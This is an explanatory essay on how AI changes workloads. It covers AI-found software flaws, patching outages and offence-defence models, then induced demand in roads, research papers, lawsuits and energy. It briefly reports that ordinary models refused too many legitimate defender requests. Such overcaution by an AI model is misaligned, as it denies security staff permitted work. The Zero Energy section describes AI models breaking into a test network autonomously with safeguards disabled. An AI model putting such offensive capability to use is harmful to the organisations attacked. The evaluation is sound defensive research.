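A patch changes working software, so it can break something. Careful organisations test patches before installing them, but the flaw stays open while they do. Suppose a bank installs 50 patches a month and one in 500 causes an outage. It can expect an outage about every ten months. If it installs 500 patches a month, it can expect one every month if it tests each patch as carefully as before, and more if it tests less.

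In mid-November 2026, a run of outages led to suspicion that AI was finding software flaws faster than they could be fixed. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple all had outages within a week. A communications failure grounded aircraft in the United States for hours (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly linked the outages to rushed repairs of flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Officials were still giving that explanation on 24 November (ABC News, 2026, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*).

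The public evidence was thinner than these statements suggest. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine incidents between 12 and 17 November. According to the reporting it collects, none was an attack, but only the NSA's outage was explicitly linked to patching. Large computer systems also fail for many ordinary reasons. Estimating how many outages the patches added would require knowing the cause of each failure and how often such failures occurred before the rush began.

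If the officials are right, some of the work of fixing flaws also creates new problems. A bank may still be better off with a few hours of downtime than with a serious flaw left open. For a minor flaw in a system that attackers can't easily reach, waiting for a tested patch may do less harm.

### Do flaws run out?

In the hypothetical program, the surge ended because the search had found most of the old flaws. Two decades before Glasswing, researchers were arguing over whether this happens in real software.

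In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted the value of looking for flaws. He compared two ways a flaw can become public. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it and the vendor announces a patch. Attackers can then use the announcement to locate the flaw and break into systems that haven't been updated. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw and uses it secretly until someone notices. The vendor then issues a patch, and other attackers can exploit the flaw in the same way as in the first case.

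The researcher's work prevents the secret phase only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. If nobody else would have found it, the announcement causes break-ins that would never have happened. Rescorla therefore thought the case for searching depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaws. That likelihood is low when flaws are so numerous that removing some barely reduces the total.

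To test whether the stock was shrinking, he used ICAT, a US government vulnerability database. He grouped flaws by the age of the software that contained them and looked for a fall in the rate of discovery as the software aged. He found no clear evidence of a fall. The data were compatible with a constant rate over long periods, but they did not establish that the rate was constant.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a decline with more detailed data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security high priority, over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. They searched the source code's history to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities was introduced. Of these, 87 (62 per cent) were already in the first version they studied. About 61 per cent of the code in the last version was also unchanged from that first version.

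Over the study, the rate at which people reported these original flaws fell by roughly half, a statistically significant decline. A model fitted to the reports estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws and that some 42 remained. But people found the original flaws slowly, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years from the release of that first version. These estimates imply that people found an average of about 0.3 per cent of the remaining flaws each week, close to the 0.2 per cent in the hypothetical program before AI.

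Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports may fall because fewer flaws remain or because searchers lose interest, and a constant rate may hide a shrinking supply of flaws if more people join the search. OpenBSD's developers are also unusually careful, so it is a poor guide to ordinary software. Still, its history is evidence that old code can become safer, and that evidence is more direct than Rescorla's.

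Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier search. The two searches may have differed in effort and scope, but the simplest explanation is that the stronger model could recognise flaws the weaker one had missed. So when a model stops finding flaws, the software may still contain others that a stronger model could find. Each better model could then bring a new surge of discoveries, with fewer flaws left to find but some that earlier models could not detect.

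Overlap between searches also helps in estimating how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If they mark 100 fish and 10 of the next 100 they catch have marks, the lake holds about 1,000. Similarly, if independent searchers keep reporting the same flaws, there are probably few others left that they could find.

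Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck's Garrity took as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of its own findings, so the increase is almost no evidence about other searchers. The 18 published findings that VulnCheck identified in September as patched before Anthropic had reported them are better evidence. The 11 duplicates among the scanner's 97 test findings may also include flaws that others found first, although that figure mixes known issues with repeated findings.

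These numbers are too small and too mixed to give a reliable estimate of how many flaws remain. The fish method also assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but some flaws are much easier to find than others, and searchers who use similar models will tend to find the same ones. Both effects increase the overlap between searches, so the method underestimates how many flaws remain.

New code also adds flaws. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 flaws entered after the first version in the study, and the first test version of Linux 7.4 was the largest ever. Anthropic expects developers eventually to catch most flaws before they release their code. That seems plausible where a search is cheap enough to run on every change, but the number of flaws released also depends on how many AI-written code introduces.

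AI search weakens Rescorla's argument in one respect, even if the stock of flaws is barely shrinking. His argument is strongest when an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw independently. If attackers can run similar models on the same public code, they are much more likely to find it, so leaving a flaw undiscovered by the software's maintainers offers less protection than it did in 2005.

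## When attackers gain the same capability

Thieves respond to attempts to stop them, whereas a pothole doesn't respond to being filled. If a council bolts down the drain covers on its main roads, some of the thieves who steal them for scrap will move to the smaller lanes. The bolts then prevent fewer thefts than the council hoped, and perhaps none.

Software attackers also adapt, and, as Rescorla pointed out, even announcing a patch can help them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If he is right, keeping the details secret while maintainers prepare a fix protects users less than it used to.

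Britain's National Cyber Security Centre traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. Its head, Richard Horne, called the situation an "ongoing contest between capable adversaries" in a lecture reported by Computer Weekly. Hostile states are unlikely to give up when one route of attack is closed.

### Equal gains

A common model of such a contest is p = A^m/(A^m + D^m), where p is the chance that an attack succeeds, A is the attacker's effort, D is the defender's, and m determines how much an advantage in effort matters. If a bank puts in nine times as much effort as its attacker and m is 1, the attack has a 10 per cent chance of success. If m is 2, the same advantage cuts the chance to about 1.2 per cent.

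An AI tool that doubles the effective effort of both sides multiplies A^m and D^m by 2^m. The factor cancels, so p stays the same even though the bank has become more capable. When m is 1, for example, 1/(1 + 9) becomes 2/(2 + 18), which is still 10 per cent. If only the bank had the tool, p would fall to about 5 per cent, and if only the attacker had it, p would rise to about 18 per cent.

This result follows from the formula, which depends only on the ratio of A to D. Real contests may depend on more than that ratio.

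### More attempts

The formula gives the chance that one attack succeeds, but AI also makes attacks easier to repeat. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. That chance stays about the same if the bank makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed but the attacker makes 10,000 attempts. If the bank's defences only keep pace, leaving the chance per attempt at 0.1 per cent, 10,000 attempts make a breach almost certain.

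These figures assume that the attempts are independent. A thousand copies of one attack on one network are not independent, because if the first fails, the rest probably will too. But if an attacker sends the same attack to a thousand different networks, and one in a thousand has the weakness it exploits, the attacker can still expect one breach. Repetition may add little to the risk for a single bank while greatly increasing the number of victims across a country. If one success could be catastrophic, even a tiny chance per attempt may be too high.

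### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. An older definition treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defence, it needs $6 million to beat a $2 million one. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the total amount of effort matters as well as the ratio. They give the counterexample of a border wall. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along all of it is worth much more than twice as much.

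Their model of software follows the same logic. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so on average it has A(N − D)/N usable flaws. The table applies this formula to a program with 10,000 flaws, with both sides searching equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
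|---|---|
| 100 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 9,000 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. The number of flaws known only to the attacker peaks when each side has found half of all the flaws. After that, the defender already knows about most of what the attacker finds, and the number falls to zero.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be practically safe, and the defender must eventually be able to defend every point fully. Before then, the attacker must have gaps to exploit. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at even one.

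Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile and both sides fire equal numbers, on average 2 missiles in 10 get through, or 20 in 100. If both sides fire more, the attacker benefits at every level, unless the defender can fill the sky so densely with interceptors that there is no path through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

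The software model leaves out newly introduced flaws, which could keep a defender from ever finding nearly all the flaws in a system. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws. This overlap is more likely if they use similar AI models.

A bigger problem in 2026 is that the model counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, even if users have not yet installed a fix. If each side finds 9,000 of the 10,000 flaws, the attacker has 900 usable flaws in the table. But in Project Glasswing, maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of reported flaws. If the defender has fixed the same share of the flaws it found, the attacker has about 8,000. So defenders gain from the later stage only if they can fix flaws about as fast as they find them.

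### Exploited flaws in 2026

According to VulnCheck figures cited by KIberblick, attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of published vulnerabilities. The number published has doubled since 2025, which implies that the number exploited has roughly doubled too. VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited vulnerabilities for 2026 by mid-November.

That is evidence that attackers were keeping pace, but it doesn't measure harm, because a flaw appears once on the list whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand. VulnCheck's list is separate from the official US catalogue of exploited flaws kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so its 1,363 entries are not additions to that catalogue.

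Attackers also seem to be moving faster. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of this drop may come from a surge of newly published flaws, which gives attackers more recent ones to choose from and would lower the median even if they worked no faster. And if VulnCheck groups flaws by publication date, the newest group leaves out those that attackers have yet to exploit, which would also lower the median.

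Even a monthly patching schedule is far too slow for some flaws. The security company CrowdStrike looked at attacks on flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration, and found that in 88 per cent of cases the attacks began within 48 hours of publication.

Because attackers use so few of the published flaws, defenders can prevent a lot of harm by choosing which to fix first. In June, CISA ordered US federal agencies to set deadlines for fixing flaws based on four questions, including whether a system is reachable from the internet and whether attackers are using the flaw. In the worst cases, an agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in.

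### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

For much of 2026, officials expected a wave of attacks but had not yet seen one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

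Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were now using software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, at little cost.

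The NCSC gave no figure for the rise. Some AI-assisted attacks may have replaced manual ones, which would make the rise in total attacks smaller. But the agency had evidence from organisations in several sectors, and its account fits the calculation about volume. It said none of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. A forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

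The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. It also said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Much of the damage therefore came from old problems that organisations already knew how to solve, and that AI had made more damaging to leave unsolved.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the strongest models can do, rather than what criminals are doing now with weaker ones. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview in April became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The testers had deliberately left a route into that network, but they left none in Zero Energy, a harder network that took five months to design and build.

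AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the typical times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
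| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At these prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs with the older Astra model and nearly 60 with the newer one. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, though they don't prove that it always succeeds.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would probably do worse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if someone had already got part of the way in. The network had automated security controls but no people watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not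 a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this test required.

The test also measured only the attackers' progress. They improved greatly between July's GPT-5.6 Sol and November's GPT-6.2 Astra, while the network stayed the same. If its owners had first used the same models to look for weaknesses, they might have fixed some. The result therefore shows that A has grown quickly, but it is little evidence about the ratio of A to D.

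NCSC analysts had expected AI to mostly improve existing techniques up to 2027. The attacks in the autumn of 2026 fit that forecast, but the Zero Energy results cast doubt on it. Both Astra models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools there, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. Criminals with comparable models would depend less on old, preventable weaknesses.

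### The Red Queen and antibiotic resistance

Biologists have studied similar contests for much longer. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen examined how long related groups of organisms had survived in the fossil record. In many sets of related groups, the risk of extinction stayed about the same however long a group had existed. This was surprising because groups that had spent longer adapting might be expected to be safer.

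Van Valen suggested that an organism's surroundings consist largely of other organisms, which are adapting too. An improvement in one species makes life harder for its competitors, predators or prey, and their improvements cancel its gain. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay in place. The contest formula gives the same result when both sides double their effort. But a constant risk of extinction could have other causes, and later researchers have disputed how common the pattern is.

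Antibiotic resistance is a less gloomy comparison. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria, while resistant ones survive and multiply, so the drug gradually becomes less effective with use. Doctors began using methicillin in 1959 against bacteria that had become resistant to penicillin, and British researchers reported strains resistant to methicillin within about two years. Resistance has undone part of the benefit of antibiotics, but far from all of it, and the drugs have saved a huge number of lives.

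Doctors can also make adaptation harder by combining drugs, as they do for tuberculosis. If one bacterium in ten million resists each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a hundred trillion resists both. Independent layers of security work the same way. An attacker with a 0.1 per cent chance of passing each of two layers has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both, and would need about a million attempts to reach the 63 per cent chance of a breach that 1,000 attempts gave against one layer. This protection is weaker if the layers are not independent, for example because one stolen password opens both.

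The analogy fails in several ways, some of which favour attackers. Bacteria mutate blindly, whereas attackers can study a defence, plan around it and sell the resulting tool to thousands of others. But attackers, unlike bacteria, can be deterred. They want something, such as money or information, and may stop if the attack costs more than it brings in or if the police start arresting them. The owner of a computer system can also often redesign it to remove whatever is being attacked, which a doctor can't do with a patient's body.

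### The advantages of defenders

Defenders can sometimes use a strong model before attackers do, which is why Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners early access. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol while it delayed Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had found that safeguards meant for attackers also slowed their own work, because ordinary models refused too many of their requests.

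Defenders' head start may be short. In 2025 tests, open models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the strongest models in cyber skills, and AISI measured a smaller gap in later tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a six-month lead means defenders' models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as attackers' models. Illegal resale of access to closed models reduces the lead further.

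The value of a lead also depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. The hypothetical program starts with 10,000 latent flaws, and developers add about 520 more in six months. In that time, AI search would find about 4,200 flaws, but the team would fix only 1,300. When attackers got a similar model, the team would still have about 2,900 known flaws to fix, and more than 6,300 others would remain undiscovered.

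Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, could remove whole classes of flaws. If the proof covers a certain kind of error, attackers won't find that error in the program however long they search. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took around 20 person-years. At the same effort per line, a proof for the Linux kernel would take more than 90,000 person-years.

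AI that writes and checks proofs could greatly reduce the work of formally verifying software, which is perhaps the best reason to think that greater capability will eventually favour defenders. But a proof covers only what its specification includes, and it usually assumes that the hardware works correctly. It also can't stop an employee from leaving a key where an attacker can find it.

Defenders' greatest advantage may be their control of the system. They can delete old code, disconnect machines and limit what each user can reach, while an attacker has to work with whatever remains. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if each side finds 3,000 of 10,000 flaws, the attacker has 2,100 usable ones. If the defender first removes code containing 4,000 flaws and both sides still find 3,000, the attacker has only 1,500. If only 3,000 flaws were left, the defender would find them all and the attacker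 would have none. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Such changes are easier to recommend than to make. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a hospital's computers can move on to another target. If the hospital's own agent crashes them while fixing a security flaw, patients may miss treatment, so the hospital has good reason to keep a person in charge of each change.

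## When easier work creates more work

Attackers make work for defenders on purpose, but work can also grow without an adversary. If the town's machine halves the cost of filling a pothole, residents may ask for more repairs, and the crew may end up as busy as before. Economists call it induced demand when people use more of something because it has become cheaper, faster or easier.

The amount of extra use depends on the elasticity of demand, η, which measures how strongly the quantity people want responds to the effort each unit takes. Suppose the number of repairs people want is proportional to c^(−η), where c is the effort one repair takes. Total effort is c times the number of repairs, so it is proportional to c^(1−η), and halving c multiplies total effort by 0.5^(1−η).

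| Elasticity η | Repairs wanted | Total effort | Share of expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | 183% |

The last column shows the rebound effect, the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels. The council expected to save half its repair budget. With an elasticity of 0.5, it saves only 29 per cent of the budget, so extra repairs cancel about two-fifths of the expected saving. A rebound above 100 per cent, which economists call backfire, means total effort rises.

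A crew with a fixed budget can now fill twice as many holes, while requests grow by a factor of 2^η. A crew that was keeping up before falls behind only when η is above 1. But if only reporting gets easier, so that residents can report a hole with one tap while the crew works at its old speed, any increase in reports adds to the crew's load, however small η is.

### Roads, coal and housework

Road building is the best-measured case. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) studied how the length of a US city's road lanes affects how much people drive there. Planners tend to build where they expect traffic, so simply comparing cities would confuse cause and effect. The study therefore used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, railway routes from 1898 and the paths of early explorers, which influenced where highways went but presumably have no other effect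 on how much people drive today.

*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* estimated that 10 per cent more interstate lanes led to about 10 per cent more driving on them. Little of this traffic came from other roads. Residents drove more, businesses moved more goods and new people moved in. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* cites nearly identical results from Japan and from 545 European cities. If lanes and traffic grow by the same percentage, each lane is as crowded as before.

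The extra trips may still be worthwhile, since people choose to make them. But if journeys take about as long as they used to, existing drivers gain almost nothing, and most new trips are ones people skipped when travel times were nearly the same. The average new trip therefore probably brings little benefit, unless the road reaches somewhere new. Each extra driver also delays the others.

Coal is the classic case of backfire. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase total coal use. Scottish ironworks had cut their coal use per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total use grew tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so iron output must have grown about thirtyfold. Cheaper iron explains some of that growth, but railways and steamships would have needed a lot more iron anyway, so the figures don't show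 how much of the extra coal use came from efficiency.

Modern estimates of the rebound effect try to isolate the extra energy use that greater efficiency causes. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 kilometres a year and changes from a car that uses 8 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres to one that uses 6. She expects to save 200 litres, but if she drives another 500 kilometres because it is cheaper, she saves only 170, a rebound of 15 per cent. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, reviewed such research and found little support for backfire, which is a rebound above 100 per cent. Most estimates are well below that, so efficiency usually saves energy.

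That doesn't quite refute Jevons. The driver's time limits how much she wants to drive, whereas people found uses for cheap steam power that had hardly existed before. Gillingham and colleagues acknowledge that rebound across a whole economy is poorly understood, especially when efficiency leads to new inventions. They also distinguish free efficiency gains from those people must pay for. A buyer who pays extra for an efficient car has less money left to spend on other things that use energy.

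When a machine saves one person work, the extra work it creates may fall to someone else, as happened with housework. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that household technology in the United States had mostly replaced the work of men, children and servants. Stoves reduced the amount of wood men had to chop, but women cooked more elaborate meals on them. Washing machines made each load easier, but families washed clothes more often and sent less to commercial laundries. One well-known estimate is that American women without paid jobs did 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s.

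The economist Valerie Ramey later found that the average time all women of working age spent on housework fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another twelve by 2005. It fell partly because more women took paid jobs. Full-time housewives' hours stayed constant, but their work produced cleaner clothes, better food and healthier children. Cowan complained that the whole family enjoyed these gains while one person did most of the work.

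### Busier workers and shorter days

AI seems to have had a similar effect on some office workers. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months in 2025. They observed people at work two days a week and held more than 40 interviews. The company offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. Designers and product managers began writing code, which gave engineers more to check. People sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving their desks, and some ran several AI agents at once. One engineer said that "you just work the same amount or even more".

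The employees chose this extra work and often enjoyed it. But Ye told Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley that expectations gradually rise until the extra effort becomes standard. It is then no longer voluntary, and colleagues who never wanted to do more have to keep up. The study describes this mechanism well, but it covers a single company and has no comparison group, so it can't show how common the mechanism is.

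According to IT Brief New Zealand, ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computers, compared 10,584 users at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent on email rose by 104 per cent and on chat by 145 per cent, and every category of application rose by at least 27 per cent. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, quotes the conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads".

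The figures don't support such a flat statement. According to TechIntelPro, the same report also found that the average workday shortened by 2 per cent, to 8 hours 44 minutes. If the measured categories filled the whole day, an increase of at least 27 per cent in each would make the day at least 27 per cent longer. So either these categories fill only part of the day or the two results describe different groups of people. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in those months.

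In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, however, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers and found that those who had used generative AI in the past week reported working 3.8 per cent less as a result. Those who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the saved time as leisure on the job.

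These are workers' own estimates from mid-2025, when AI tools were weaker than in late 2026. Still, they are compatible with the American study. An employee whose manager wants one report a week has no reason to write two, so demand for that work is inelastic. But a software company usually has a long list of things it would build if building were cheaper.

### More papers for the same reviewers

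In research, AI makes papers easier to write, but volunteers still do most of the reviewing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. It identified AI-assisted abstracts by their vocabulary and counted each author as an AI adopter from their first such abstract. Adopters then posted 36 per cent more papers than similar authors on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. They posted 53 per cent more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60 per cent more on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

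These figures are probably too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, noticed a flaw in how the study dated adoption. Suppose a detector flags one paper in five at random. The month before an author's first flagged paper can't contain any flagged papers, so it tends to be a month in which the author wrote less. If papers appear at random times, average output in that month is 20 per cent below normal. Output in later months then looks 25 per cent higher, even though the author's habits haven't changed.

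To test this on real data, Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". The rule produced as large an apparent rise in output as the AI detector had. An AI detector applied to the years before ChatGPT also produced an apparent rise, though a smaller one.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the bias was real but argued that it explained only part of the result. When they classified authors by their 2023 papers, AI users' output was 17 to 25 per cent higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, but this comparison had no control group. A second comparison, whose control group included future adopters, gave an increase of about 7 per cent, which they consider a lower bound. AI users probably did become more productive,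 though by less than the headline figures, and neither estimate shows that AI was the cause.

The load on journals is easier to see. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied *Organization Science*, a management journal that some of them edit. The journal received 42 per cent more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. They used a commercial detector to score every abstract for AI writing and tracked the outcomes of papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

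| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Sent to reviewers | Invited to revise | Submissions per invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 1,550 | 329 | 8 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 471 | 101 | 8 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 310 | 40 | 18 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 144 | 15 | 32 |

Editors looked at about 32 heavily AI-written papers for each one they invited for revision, compared with 8 for papers with little AI writing. The gap is partly due to timing. Of the 144 heavily AI-written papers sent to reviewers, 46 had been neither rejected nor invited for revision, presumably because many were recent. If those 46 are invited at the same rate as the other reviewed papers, the figure will fall from 32 to about 21.

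AI may not have made any individual paper worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, heavy use of AI no longer had a significant effect on the editors' decisions. Instead, AI may have let authors whose papers were already likely to be rejected submit more of them. AI-written submissions also grew faster at business schools that had responded strongly to a ranking based on publication counts. Because these schools reward the number of papers, their researchers' output increases more when writing becomes easier.

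Extra papers can be valuable, and one good paper may be worth the time spent rejecting many bad ones. In the preprint study, output increased most among researchers with Asian names, many of whom had been losing time writing in a second language. But editors now find it harder to spot the good papers quickly. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with complex prose used to be more likely to be published, but that among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be.

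Reviewers are using AI too. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that more than 30 per cent of the journal's reviews show some AI involvement. This could help solve problems faster, but the heavily AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data than those written by people. If a faster review misses a mistake in the data, the paper's readers are left to deal with it.

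### Lawsuits without lawyers

AI has also made it easier to draft a lawsuit. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model someone who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $12,000 and wins 60 per cent of the time, while a person acting alone wins 20 per cent and spends $3,000 worth of effort on drafting. Acting alone is the best choice for claims worth between $15,000 and $22,500, while smaller claims aren't worth pursuing and larger ones justify a lawyer.

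If AI halves the drafting effort, the range widens to between $7,500 and $26,250. Some of the new self-represented cases come from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. The others, worth between $7,500 and $15,000, would never have reached a court.

Self-represented cases have risen sharply. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party rose from a long-run average of 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a similar rise among plaintiffs, from an average of 4,152 people a quarter suing without a lawyer before ChatGPT's release to 6,423 after it. Cases filed through a lawyer fell by about 1,000 a quarter. Even if all of those had instead been filed without one, more than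 half of the increase in self-represented cases would be additional lawsuits.

AI may not have caused all of this. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove it did. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea points to rising debt as another possible cause and notes that self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the financial crisis.

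The recent rise is much larger, at 55 per cent. Zhang and colleagues, who work for an AI company, also compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 federal districts. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. Prisoners have little access to chatbots, so this is consistent with AI causing the difference. But falling behind on a loan is also mainly a problem outside prison, so the comparison doesn't rule out Tashea's explanation. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived because they could not pay fell from 42 to 36 per cent. This is better evidence against that explanation, because hard times would normally push the share up.

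More lawsuits might mean more justice. Cohen-Sasson points out that if people without lawyers win as often as before, more of them will win in total, and that being heard has value even for those who lose. But among finished cases in two large categories of lawsuit, courts dismissed 61 per cent of the complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 54 per cent of the others. The seemingly AI-written complaints cited more law, but there was no sign that they won more often.

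The burden on courts is also smaller than the rise in self-represented cases suggests, because total federal civil filings grew by only about 3 per cent. Judges may still be busier, since a plaintiff without a lawyer often needs more of a court's time. Each defendant also has to respond or pay someone to do so.

### Electricity for AI and savings from AI

Data centres are the modern counterpart of Jevons's furnaces. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used by a typical Gemini text prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, but the industry's total electricity use kept growing. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It expected this to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Nobody knows how much lower the total would be if each prompt still used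 as much energy as before.

AI can also save energy elsewhere, for example by running factories and heating systems more efficiently. The IEA estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035, while generating electricity for data centres would emit between 300 and 500 million tonnes. On those figures, rebound would have to cancel at least 64 per cent of the savings before data centres emitted more than AI avoided.

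The savings estimate is less certain than the data-centre estimate, however. Companies are already building the data centres, whereas the savings depend on thousands of other firms adopting the right tools, and the IEA saw no momentum that would ensure they did. If those firms achieved only a fifth of the potential savings, the total would be 280 million tonnes, less than the lowest estimate for data centres.

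### Who pays for the extra volume

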